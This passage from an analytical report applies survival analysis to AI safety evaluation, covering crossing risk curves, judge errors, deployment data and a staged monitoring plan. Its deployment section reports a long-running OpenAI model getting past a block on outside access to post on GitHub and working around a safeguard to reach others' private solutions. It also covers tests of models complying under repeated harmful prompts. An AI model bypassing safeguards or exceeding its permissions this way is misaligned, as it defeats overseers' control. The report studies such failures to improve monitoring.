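| Curves cross early (over 60% surviving) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Curves cross midway (40–60% surviving) | 45% | 86% | 97% |
| Curves cross late (20–40% surviving) | 6% | 99% | 100% |

Neyman's smooth test models the changing hazard ratio as a combination of smooth curves. For late crossings, the log-rank test has 6% power, barely above the 5% rate at which it would find a difference between identical groups. When hazards are proportional, the two-stage and Neyman tests have almost as much power as the log-rank test, at least with 50 subjects per group. With 20 per group, the two-stage test's power was 69%, compared with 78% for the log-rank test.

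Shorter follow-up made the log-rank test appear to work better. For late crossings with 100 subjects per group, its power was 8% with no censoring, 62% with 40% censoring and over 99% with 60% censoring. In the last case, the observations ended at time 2.5, but the true curves crossed at about 5.5, so the test was reliably detecting the early lead of the group that would later fall behind. A check of the proportional hazards assumption found a violation in only 551 of the 5,000 samples.

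Klinglmüller and colleagues reached a more favorable view of the log-rank test. Their crossing scenarios had up to 500 patients and 375 deaths. The treatment raised the hazard by 50% for the first two to six months, then reduced it to between 30% and 64% of the control group's. The log-rank test had less power than tests emphasizing middle or late deaths, but its power stayed close to the 80% target when the hazards crossed at moderate times. It was among the most powerful tests in more than half of all 10,608 scenarios, most of which did not involve crossing hazards. Weighted tests were considerably better in about a fifth of scenarios, and MaxCombo was never far behind the best test.

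These findings are compatible because the crossings happened at different times. In Klinglmüller and colleagues' crossing scenarios, the hazards crossed early, and the large later benefit outweighed the early harm. In Li and colleagues' scenarios with late crossings, the effects before and after the crossing were nearly balanced. An evaluator who doesn't know where the curves might cross has good reason to use MaxCombo or the two-stage procedure as a first check.

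Neither study resembles a safety test in which 96% of runs never fail. Li and colleagues censored at most 60% of subjects. Klinglmüller and colleagues' main scenarios had 375 failures, which would take more than 9,000 runs to observe in a model that fails 4% of the time. With a few dozen failures, no statistical test will reveal much about when failures happen.

Dormuth, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Which test for crossing survival curves?*, used data from real trials instead. They searched 1,400 recent cancer papers for trials whose curves crossed once or twice and whose log-rank test was not significant. They found 15 whose data they could reconstruct from the published curves, and added three from an earlier paper.

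| Test | Significant results in 18 trials |
|---|---|
| Log-rank | 0 |
| Mean survival time | 3 |
| Two-stage | 5 |
| Area between curves | 5 |
| MaxCombo | 7 |
| Multiple-direction log-rank | 8 |

The last test combines several weighted log-rank tests into one statistic, and Dormuth and colleagues recommend it when nobody knows how the hazards will behave. But the log-rank test found zero significant results because of how they selected the trials. Nobody knows which of the 18 pairs of treatments truly differ, so a test that found eight significant results is not necessarily better than one that found five. The tests also disagreed sharply about individual trials. In one, MaxCombo gave p < 0.001 and the two-stage procedure gave p = 0.26. An evaluator should therefore name the test before seeing any results.

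### What would show a reversal

A significant result from any test of equal survival means that the curves differ somewhere, but not necessarily that they cross. They might differ early and then meet, or one model might be safer throughout. Rejecting proportional hazards doesn't show that they cross either, because a hazard ratio that rises from 0.2 to 0.5 isn't constant, yet the same model has the lower hazard throughout. The result of a proportional hazards test can also depend on how the analyst scales time, as the correction to the Vioxx trial showed. Dormuth and colleagues advise against using such a test to choose a survival test, because each extra test adds another chance of error. They suggest using a survival test that works whether or not hazards are proportional.

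To show a reversal, an evaluator needs significant differences in opposite directions at two horizons. For A and B, the evaluator could choose hours 10 and 100 in advance. With 200 runs of each model, each lasting 100 hours, the evaluator would typically find B safer at hour 10 (p ≈ 0.001) and A safer at hour 100 (p < 0.0001). Testing at two horizons chosen in advance needs no correction for multiple comparisons because both results must be significant, but searching the whole curve for the most favorable pair would need one.

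Many published crossings do not meet this standard. Klinglmüller and colleagues reconstructed a trial in which 419 patients with esophageal cancer received either the immunotherapy drug nivolumab or chemotherapy. The hazards crossed at about two and a half months and the survival curves at about five months. At 12 months, survival was 12 percentage points higher with nivolumab, with an interval from 2 to 22 points. Over the first six months, nivolumab patients lived an average of 0.18 months less, but the interval ran from 0.47 months less to 0.11 months more. The data support a late benefit, but the early harm could be due to chance.

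The evidence is even weaker for ADI-PEG20, the drug in the 68-patient mesothelioma trial whose curves crossed at about ten months. Its overall hazard ratio was 0.68, with an interval from 0.39 to 1.16. Dehbi and colleagues rejected proportional hazards (p = 0.02). Patients on the drug lost half a month of survival before the crossing, a 6% reduction. After ten months, their average survival time was about twice the control group's, but even that difference was not significant.

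Splitting a comparison where the estimated curves cross guarantees that the differences on each side have opposite signs, even if the true curves are identical. Only the size of those differences is evidence of a real crossing, and ordinary p-values overstate that evidence because the split was chosen using the same data. Dehbi and colleagues prefer cutoffs chosen in advance, but they acknowledge that in their own examples no one would have known the cutoffs before seeing the data.

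*A Nonparametric Statistical Method for Two Crossing Survival Curves* (2021) has a worked example with very similar figures, a hazard ratio of 0.67 and a split at time 10. The log-rank test gave p = 0.147, a test of the difference in mean survival time gave p = 0.133, and a test of the area between the curves gave p = 0.031. The curves therefore probably differ, but the area test gave p = 0.36 for the period before the split, so the early lead is unproven.

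### Estimating when the curves cross

A buyer may also want to know when a reversal happens, but estimates of the crossing time are often too imprecise to use because the two curves are close together near the crossing. With 200 runs each of A and B, the gap in cumulative risk at hour 18 has a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points, and the true gap there changes by only 0.8 points an hour. Dividing the standard error by this rate gives a standard error of more than four hours for the crossing time, so a 95% interval would run from about hour 9 to hour 27.

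If B's later hazard were 0.012 instead of 0.02, the curves would cross at hour 50 and separate so slowly that the interval would stretch from near the start of the run to well past hour 100. *Crossing points in survival analysis sensitively depend on system conditions* (2018) finds more generally that when Weibull-like curves have similar shapes, small errors become large errors in the crossing point. According to the paper, methods that treat the estimated crossing point as known can also understate the uncertainty.

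Li and colleagues cite a method by Cheng and colleagues for putting a confidence interval around the first time two hazards cross. Comparing hazards gives earlier warning than comparing survival curves, but hazards are harder to estimate. *Nonparametric Analysis of Delayed Treatment Effects using Single-Crossing Constraints* (2021) estimates that the hazards in one immunotherapy trial cross at 2.4 months, but describes the underlying hazard estimates as very uneven and hard to interpret. Its method assumes that the hazards cross at most once.

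### One trial with three different answers

The same statistical test can give different results depending on the date of the analysis. Gregory, Bolland and colleagues (1997), in *Cautionary tales of survival analysis*, reanalyzed a European trial of treatments for locally advanced breast cancer. All the patients had radiotherapy, and the investigators randomly assigned them to chemotherapy, hormone therapy, both or neither. Gregory and colleagues used the records of 363 patients to calculate the result a log-rank test would have given every 30 days for nearly ten years.

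| Date of analysis | Chemotherapy | Hormone therapy |
|---|---|---|
| June 1984 | Better survival (hazard ratio 0.62, p = 0.028) | Not significant (hazard ratio 0.78, p = 0.27) |
| March 1988, as published | Not significant (p = 0.19) | Not significant (p = 0.06) |
| August 1989 | Not significant | Better survival, highly significant |

The two treatments switched rank for different reasons. Hormone therapy lowered the death rate by a similar amount in each of six periods of follow-up, and the effect became easier to detect in later analyses because they included more deaths. Chemotherapy's hazard ratio rose from 0.53 in the first period to 1.74 in the third, then fell below 1 again. In 1984, most of the data came from the early period, when chemotherapy looked best.

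The investigators almost stopped the trial because of an informal analysis around that time. Gregory and colleagues note that none of the usual formal rules for interim analyses would have stopped it. Chemotherapy's survival lead narrowed in the third and fourth years, then widened again, so the crossing hazards did not produce a lasting reversal.

AI evaluators can make the same mistake in a few days. If they start week-long runs on different days and check the results on day three, every failure they see will have happened in the first three days of a run. If they also check daily and stop as soon as one model is significantly ahead, they will tend to pick whichever model does better early on. They can avoid this by setting the analysis date in advance or using a stopping rule designed for repeated checks.

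### Survival tests on language models

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models, but their published analyses do not test whether the models' rankings reverse.

Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, sent 60 harmful prompts to each of three small models. Topol repeated each prompt word for word until the model complied or had resisted ten times. The overall results were:

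| Model | Resisted 5 attempts | Resisted 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 97% | 93% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92% | 90% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 57% | 48% |

In log-rank tests, Phi-3 was less safe than either Llama or Qwen (p < 0.0001 for both), and Llama and Qwen did not differ significantly (p = 0.48). Topol reports no check of proportional hazards. The check hardly matters for Phi-3, whose survival curve is below the other two throughout, but it matters for Llama and Qwen because five of Llama's six failures happened in the first five attempts, compared with two of Qwen's four. Their curves could cross after ten attempts, but the two models' combined total of ten failures is far too few to tell.

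Topol suggests that a model with a high but rapidly falling hazard, such as Phi-3, may suit brief, monitored use. The survival curves suggest otherwise, since Phi-3 was already much less safe after five attempts. Its hazard may also be falling because the easier prompts succeed first and leave the harder ones, which is a frailty effect.

*Time-To-Inconsistency* has much more data, with 36,951 turns from nine models. Each conversation began with a question the model answered correctly, followed by up to eight attempts to talk it out of that answer. The first wrong answer counted as a failure. The paper did check the proportional hazards assumption, and found that the effect of sudden changes between the user's messages varied over time (p = 0.032 in the simpler statistical model). Differences between language models in the effect of topic changes also varied over time (p = 0.003).

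Neither result shows that two models changed places. The paper's log-rank tests compare high-risk with low-risk conversations, not one language model with another. Its preferred survival models, called *accelerated failure time* models, can't represent a reversal either. In these models, switching to another language model in an otherwise identical conversation multiplies the time to failure by a constant, so the two survival curves never cross. To look for reversals in this data, an analyst could plot a separate survival curve for each language model and compare the curves at an early and a late turn, such as turns two and eight.

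Bogdanov and colleagues, who ran the marshmallow test on eight models, used a regression with a similar limitation. It estimates the chance of giving in at each of the 20 steps, plus one constant adjustment for each model. The regression therefore keeps the models' hazards in the same order at every step, although the measured hazards had three different shapes. Letting each model's adjustment vary by step would allow the order to change. The 84,540 runs should be enough to test for the suspected crossing between GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B.

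### Comparing many models

A ranking of 20 models, like Gray Swan's, contains 190 pairs. If all the models were equally safe, about ten pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level at any given horizon by chance. A reversal requires significant differences at both horizons, but false reversals can still occur. If every pair truly differed at the short horizon and tied at the long one, each would have a 2.5% chance of a significant difference in the opposite direction at the long horizon, producing almost five false reversals across the ranking.

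The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of pairs, which here gives about 0.00026. Keeping 80% power at that threshold takes roughly 2.6 times as many runs. A buyer choosing between two or three models can avoid most of these extra runs by naming those models before testing.

Six of Topol's 12 comparisons were significant at 5%, including one in which Qwen resisted prompts in the "general harm" category better than Llama did (p = 0.037). Correcting for 12 tests would lower the threshold to 0.004, so that result would no longer be significant. The other five, which all involve Phi-3, would still be significant.

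Evaluators can also report groups of models instead of a full ranking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were significantly safer than the other models they tested. If models from different groups switched order over time, that would be more convincing evidence of a crossing than a switch between two adjacent models in a long ranking.

### Runs that share a scenario

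The standard log-rank test treats every run as independent. Suppose each model's 200 runs were eight repeats of 25 scenarios, with a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario. Correcting for this clustering would shrink the hour-ten result from Z = 3.2 to about 1.5, which is no longer significant. Running both models on the same scenarios would recover some of the lost precision.

*Time-To-Inconsistency* only partly deals with this problem. Its standard errors for one type of survival model account for correlation between turns within a conversation, but not for all nine models having answered the same questions.

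One solution is to make the scenario the unit of analysis. The evaluator calculates the difference between the models' cumulative risks in each scenario, once at the short horizon and once at the long one. A sign-flip test like Zhao's can then show whether chance could explain the average difference at each horizon.

Another option is a stratified log-rank test, which calculates observed minus expected failures within each scenario before adding them up. It therefore compares the models only on runs in the same scenario, which prevents differences between scenarios from looking like changes over time. Klinglmüller and colleagues suggest a stratified analysis for IPASS, a lung cancer trial in which each mutation group had a consistently better treatment but the combined curves crossed. Opposite results in different scenarios can still cancel in the total, so the evaluator should also look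 at each scenario's results.

### Judge errors in longer runs

Survival analysis stops at the first recorded failure, so longer runs are more likely to end in a false alarm. If an automated judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, about 10% of ten-attempt sequences will contain a false failure. That is as high as the failure rate Topol recorded for Llama and higher than Qwen's. Topol's judge disagreed with human labels in 17.1% of 749 test cases, but Topol does not report how many of these were false alarms. The judge's errors could explain all of the small difference between Llama and Qwen.

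Missed violations can hide or delay a reversal in the ranking. Suppose violations can recur during a run, and the judge catches all of them in the first ten hours but only half after that, for both A and B. Their measured curves will then cross at hour 26 instead of hour 18, so a 24-hour test would show B ahead at every horizon.

If a judge misses more of one model's violations than another's, the measured risk curves can cross even when the true curves do not. Suppose model G commits violations at a rate of 0.010 per hour and model K at 0.012, so K is always more dangerous. The judge catches 90% of G's violations throughout, but its detection rate for K falls from 90% to 50% after hour ten. The measured curves then cross at hour 16, and K appears safer from there on. This could happen if K's later violations were of a kind that judges tend to overlook. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that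 their judge missed some subtle unsafe actions that their script caught in tasks involving security and passwords. More runs would make the false reversal look more certain, because the judge's error does not average out.

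## Using early deployment as evidence about later risk

Once a company deploys a model, it starts to collect data that its tests could not provide, on real jobs of every length. A few good weeks may suggest that the next few months will go well, and the record so far may justify re-ranking models. Whether either inference is reasonable depends on how many hours the models worked, how long the individual runs lasted, and which users had already given up on them.

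### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods and was using it internally, with limited access and monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model then took unwanted actions that existing evaluations had not captured, and the company paused access.

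OpenAI attributes the failures to the model's persistence. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, while the benchmark's instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and got past the block on outside access after about an hour. Earlier models gave up on that part of the task. In another case, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. A safeguard blocked its first attempt, so the model worked around the safeguard and told the user it was doing so.

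OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well in long runs, which fits Gamage's results on formatting rules. It trained the model to retain them better and reports that it then stayed aligned for longer. The company built new evaluations from the incidents, gave users a clearer view of long runs, and added a monitor that can pause a run and reviews it as a whole, not just action by action. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access, and on July 20 it wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

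OpenAI's safety tests missed a risk that appeared when a model worked for longer. This doesn't show that safety rankings reversed as runs got longer, because OpenAI gives no failure rates by run length for this model or its predecessors, and it doesn't say that this model had looked safer than they did in short tests, so the new model may have been riskier at every length.

The earlier models' tendency to give up also complicates any comparison, because giving up is a competing event. A model that often quits would have a low cumulative risk in long runs even if it were just as likely as other models to break a rule while still working.

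### Four clocks in deployment data

In a controlled test, the evaluator can hold nearly everything constant except the age of a run, meaning the time since it started. In live use, the time since the model's release, the version of the model and its safeguards, and the user's experience also change.

People supervise an agent differently once they are used to it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's figures for its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent work without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. A failure in month three may therefore have happened under quite different supervision from a failure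 in week one.

Agent runs also get longer over time. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that among the longest Claude Code sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. The rise was smooth across model releases, so new models alone probably don't explain it.

A company that ignores run age can easily rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose experienced users keep using an older model, X, for long jobs, while newcomers mostly try a newer model, Y, on short ones.

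| Age of run | X, hours at risk | X, failures | Y, hours at risk | Y, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 hours | 2,000 | 2 | 9,000 | 18 |
| Over 10 hours | 8,000 | 40 | 1,000 | 10 |
| All | 10,000 | 42 | 10,000 | 28 |

Y has a third fewer failures than X over the same number of hours, but its hazard is twice X's in both rows. Its overall failure rate is lower only because its runs were shorter. If users later gave Y longer jobs, that rate would rise, and the company might conclude that the model had deteriorated.

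The effect of run age is the easiest to isolate, because any week of data contains both young and old runs. New users who join late make it possible to separate users' experience from time since release. The effect of the model version is harder to isolate. If the developer updates a model in week five and the failure rate changes that week, the cause might be the update or the arrival of a new type of customer. The developer can find out by keeping the old version in use for a while and randomly assigning jobs to the old or new version. Random assignment would also have prevented the problem with X and Y.

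### What several quiet weeks can establish

OpenAI's several weeks without a serious circumvention are reassuring, but we can't tell how reassuring without knowing how many hours the model worked. If the hazard is constant, we can apply the 3/n rule to hours instead of runs. After T hours with no failures, the hazard could still plausibly be as high as about 3/T per hour. The hours of exposure below are invented.

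| Hours at risk without a failure | Highest plausible hazard per hour | Risk over a week-long run at that hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.006 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 0.0006 | 10% |
| 50,000 | 0.00006 | 1% |

Any of these totals could describe several weeks of limited use. Fifty ten-hour runs would produce the first, and 5,000 such runs the last.

The age of the runs matters as much as the total number of quiet hours. If only 100 of 5,000 quiet hours came after hour 24 of a run, the late hazard could still be as high as 0.03 per hour. At that rate, a run that had reached hour 24 safely would have about an even chance of failing in the following day. The other 4,900 hours are evidence about the late hazard only if the hazard is constant.

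Comparing the quiet weeks with the weeks before the pause has the same problem. Suppose that before the pause, the model caused an average of one serious failure per week. If usage returned to its old level and nothing had improved, the probability of four weeks without a failure would be about 2%, so four such weeks would be good evidence that the changes worked. At a quarter of the old usage, the probability would be 37%. OpenAI describes the restored access as limited, but doesn't compare usage before and after the pause.

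A week with no recorded failures may also contain failures that nobody noticed. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how many cases an earlier version of its monitoring missed in open-ended real traffic. If a monitor catches half of all failures, the true hazards are twice those in the table. OpenAI's replay test gives some idea of the new monitor's performance, but only on a few kinds of failure the company already knew about.

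Even with thorough monitoring and plenty of exposure, the weeks without incidents would be evidence about the whole system, not the model alone, because OpenAI changed the training, the monitor and the users' controls at about the same time. A customer who gets the model without that monitor can't assume it will have as few incidents.

### Users and tasks that have dropped out

Medical researchers made a related mistake with hormone therapy. Before the Women's Health Initiative trial, large observational studies had suggested that women who took hormones after menopause had less heart disease. In the Nurses' Health Study, which followed American nurses for decades, current users had roughly 40% less heart disease than women who had never taken hormones. The trial found more heart disease among women who took hormones, especially in the first year.

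Part of the discrepancy probably arose because women who chose hormones were healthier to begin with. Many of the current users had also been taking hormones for years. Women who had a heart attack or stopped treatment soon after starting were underrepresented in this group, so a comparison based on it could easily miss an early harm.

In *Observational Studies Analyzed Like Randomized Experiments* (2008), Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalyzed the nurses' records as a series of trials. Each trial included women who had not recently used hormones. It compared those who then started with those who did not, following both groups from that point, whether or not the starters later stopped. The hazard ratio for heart disease was 1.42 in the first two years and 0.96 over the whole follow-up. In the Women's Health Initiative, the hormone group had about 1.5 times as much heart disease as the placebo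 group over the first two years, so the reanalysis came much closer to the trial than the original analysis had. The reanalysis's confidence interval for the first two years, 0.92 to 2.20, was still wide enough to include no harm.

The companies still using an AI agent in month three resemble the nurses who had taken hormones for years. Suppose 1,000 companies adopt an agent, and each drops it after its first serious failure. The chance of such a failure is 30% a week for the 200 companies for whose work the agent is poorly suited, and 1% a week for the other 800.

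| Week | Companies still using the agent | Of these, badly suited | Failure rate that week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 6.8% |
| 5 | 816 | 48 | 2.7% |
| 9 | 750 | 12 | 1.5% |

The failure rate falls by nearly four-fifths, although the agent is no safer for any company. The cause is again frailty, this time among companies rather than scenarios. A company that adopts the agent in week nine and doesn't know how well the agent suits it faces a risk of 6.8% in its first week, not 1.5%.

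Tasks drop out in the same way. A team whose agent damages a database will probably stop giving it database work, and the agent's record will then improve. If the team passes its difficult jobs to a second model, that model's record will get worse. The two could swap places in a ranking based on current use even though neither model had changed.

To adapt Hernán's method, the company would start a clock at first use for each user and each type of task, and keep users who leave in the analysis. It would then compare the first-week failure rates of users who joined in month one and users who joined in month three. If the rate is the same in both groups but lower among long-standing users, people have probably learned to avoid the agent's weaknesses or have left because of them. At least one version of the analysis should count jobs that move between models toward the model that had them first.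 These steps do not correct for differences between the people who choose each model, which is another reason to assign jobs at random where possible.

### Failure rates that developers publish

AI developers do not yet routinely publish tables of live failures by run age, though they more often publish incident reports. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came out in September 2026 with six reports of concerning behavior from the previous six months, but calculating a rate from six incidents also requires the number of hours at risk. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a monitoring system with layers ranging from probes of the model's internal activity to human responders. A system like this could supply both the number of failures and the hours at risk.

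OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for different lengths of time, though only from tests, for dots, which are always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI gave the model simulated time budgets of four minutes, 30 minutes, four hours and one year, along with a clock and a way to wait. In one test, a warning blocked an action, and OpenAI measured how often the model looked for another way to do it. The rates were 17.2%, 15.4%, 15.4% and 15.0%, respectively, which OpenAI takes to mean that the time budget makes no meaningful difference.

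That is weak evidence about long runs, because the model was told it could take up to a year but did not work that long. OpenAI notes that the model spent less simulated time on tasks in the one-year setting, so the slightly lower rate may reflect less engagement.

Another test of dots is more informative because the agent had more work to do. It received an initial task, five or ten related tasks and then a final task, all in the same environment. The limits on what it could do often changed without notice. OpenAI saw no severe violations. The share of samples flagged for a moderate violation, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, rose from 8.6% with five intermediate tasks to 19.7% with ten.

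If flags could arise at any task, with the same hazard at each, going from seven tasks to twelve would have raised the rate to only about 14%. The extra five tasks appear to have been about twice as risky, on average, as the first seven. This calculation relies on the prefix assumption, since the longer chains were separate episodes, and it does not show how the models' ranking changes with chain length.

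OpenAI also simulated how Astra would behave in its employees' coding work. It removed the final turn from 54,218 past tasks and had both Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one. Astra was flagged for serious misalignment in 34 tasks (0.063%) and Sol in 73 (0.135%). If the tasks are independent, a difference this large is very unlikely to be chance. Over 1,000 such tasks, the chance of at least one flag would be 47% for Astra and 74% for Sol.

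The same data could show how the two models compare as conversations get longer, if OpenAI broke the flags down by the length of the preceding conversation. The comparison would be limited because dividing the 107 total flags among several lengths would leave few at each, and because Astra and Sol would be continuing other models' conversations rather than their own.

Forecasts of this kind hold up fairly well after release, at least for common behaviors. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared predicted rates of 20 kinds of undesired behavior with the rates after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly tenfold. The twofold difference between Astra and Sol is larger than the typical error but much smaller than the worst ones. Much of the error came from imperfect simulation, especially in the worst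 cases, and less came from changes in how people used the new model.

This is encouraging for projecting from early use to later use, but OpenAI simulated only one response at a time. OpenAI also says the method cannot be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A violation that tends to appear on the second day of a run could be rarer than this in early traffic and still be common among two-day runs.

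### A monitoring plan

A company can get much better evidence from early use if it decides beforehand what to record and how it will respond to the results. For every run, it needs to record when the run started and ended, why it ended, when the first violation occurred, which version of the model and its safeguards was in use, and how many runs the user had done before. It can then report failures and hours at risk for each range of run ages, as in the table for X and Y. When the monitor pauses a run, the company should stop counting that run's hours and count the pause separately.

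Run length should also increase in stages. OpenAI already limits who can use a new model at first, as it did with Astra before making the model more widely available inside the company. It could limit run time in a similar way, for example by stopping runs at 10 hours in the first stage, 24 in the second and 100 in the third, with each extension depending on the results so far.

People will want to check those results every day, but repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If someone applies an ordinary 5% test after each of ten equal batches of data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, from the 1940s, avoids this by using thresholds that limit the false alarm rate however often anyone checks.

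To use it, the company chooses a risk that it can accept and one that it can't. Suppose it accepts an accumulated hazard of 0.0125 for each pass through a stage, or a risk of about 1.2%, and wants to avoid 0.05, or about 5%. A pass means one run going through all the new hours of that stage, such as hours 10 to 24. After N failures in n passes, the company calculates

L = N × ln(0.05/0.0125) − n × (0.05 − 0.0125) = 1.386N − 0.0375n.

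L measures how much better the higher hazard fits the data than the lower one. The company pauses the model if L reaches 3 and lengthens the runs if L falls to −3. The chance of ever making the wrong decision is at most 5%, whether that means pausing when the true hazard is acceptable or lengthening the runs when it is 0.05 or more.

| Failures so far | Pause if they occur within | Lengthen runs after |
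|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 80 passes |
| 1 | – | 117 passes |
| 2 | – | 154 passes |
| 3 | 31 passes | 191 passes |
| 4 | 67 passes | 228 passes |

If the company checked only once, at a time fixed in advance, 60 clean passes would have been enough to rule out the higher hazard. The other 20 are needed so that it can check at any time. The limits assume that runs fail independently, so the passes should come from many different jobs. With three stages, the chance of pausing a good model at some point could also reach 15%, unless the company uses stricter limits.

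Models A and B from the opening example illustrate this. A has an accumulated hazard of 0.10 in its first ten hours, so the company would almost certainly pause it in the first stage. B's is 0.02, so it would probably get through that stage, though slowly. In hours 10 to 24, B's accumulated hazard is 0.28 per pass, so its third failure would typically come after about 11 passes and trigger a pause. If the company had instead started B on 80 unsupervised runs of 100 hours, about 67 would have failed.

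Zhao's experiments suggest that an agent that knows it has 100 hours may do worse in hour five than one that has only ten. The company should therefore keep checking the early hours after each extension. It should also start a new count whenever the developer changes the model or its safeguards.

These statistical limits never trigger a pause before the third failure, which is too late if the failure is as serious as deleting a customer database. A single grave violation should stop the model at once, and the company should decide beforehand what counts as grave and who can restart the model.

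The company needs a separate rule for re-ranking two models, based on their cumulative risk at the intended run length. It can estimate this risk by multiplying each model's failure rate in each range of run ages by the length of that range, adding the results and converting the total into a probability of failure. If it plans five equally spaced comparisons, requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

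### The cost of learning from live use

Learning about a model's failures from real use means letting some of them happen, often to people who did not agree to take part. The effects can also be hard to undo. In OpenAI's case, the company quickly closed its model's public submission on GitHub, but other benchmark participants had already seen it and used its approach. The copying was harmless and may even have helped them, but leaked customer data would spread the same way.

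Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, adds that learning from incidents works if a developer uses them to find the underlying problem, but that a developer who keeps patching the latest symptom is "sitting on a time bomb". This criticism also applies to tests built from past incidents, because a model can pass all of them and still fail in a new way when runs next get longer.

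The main reply is that some failures can be found only through deployment. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that unknown problems inevitably appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use. OpenAI similarly argues that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behavior, and that limited access allowed it to notice the problems and pause. Since every model will eventually have real users, it is better to start with a few and monitor their use closely.

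This argument supports staged deployment, but it doesn't justify short tests. The GitHub incident happened during an evaluation and took the model about an hour, so a long enough run in a properly isolated environment might have revealed the same behavior without outside effects. A developer should run the longest practical tests before release and rely on live use only for what those tests cannot reproduce. If a single failure would be catastrophic, developers should not use live monitoring to measure the risk, because even the best stopping rule can respond only after a failure.
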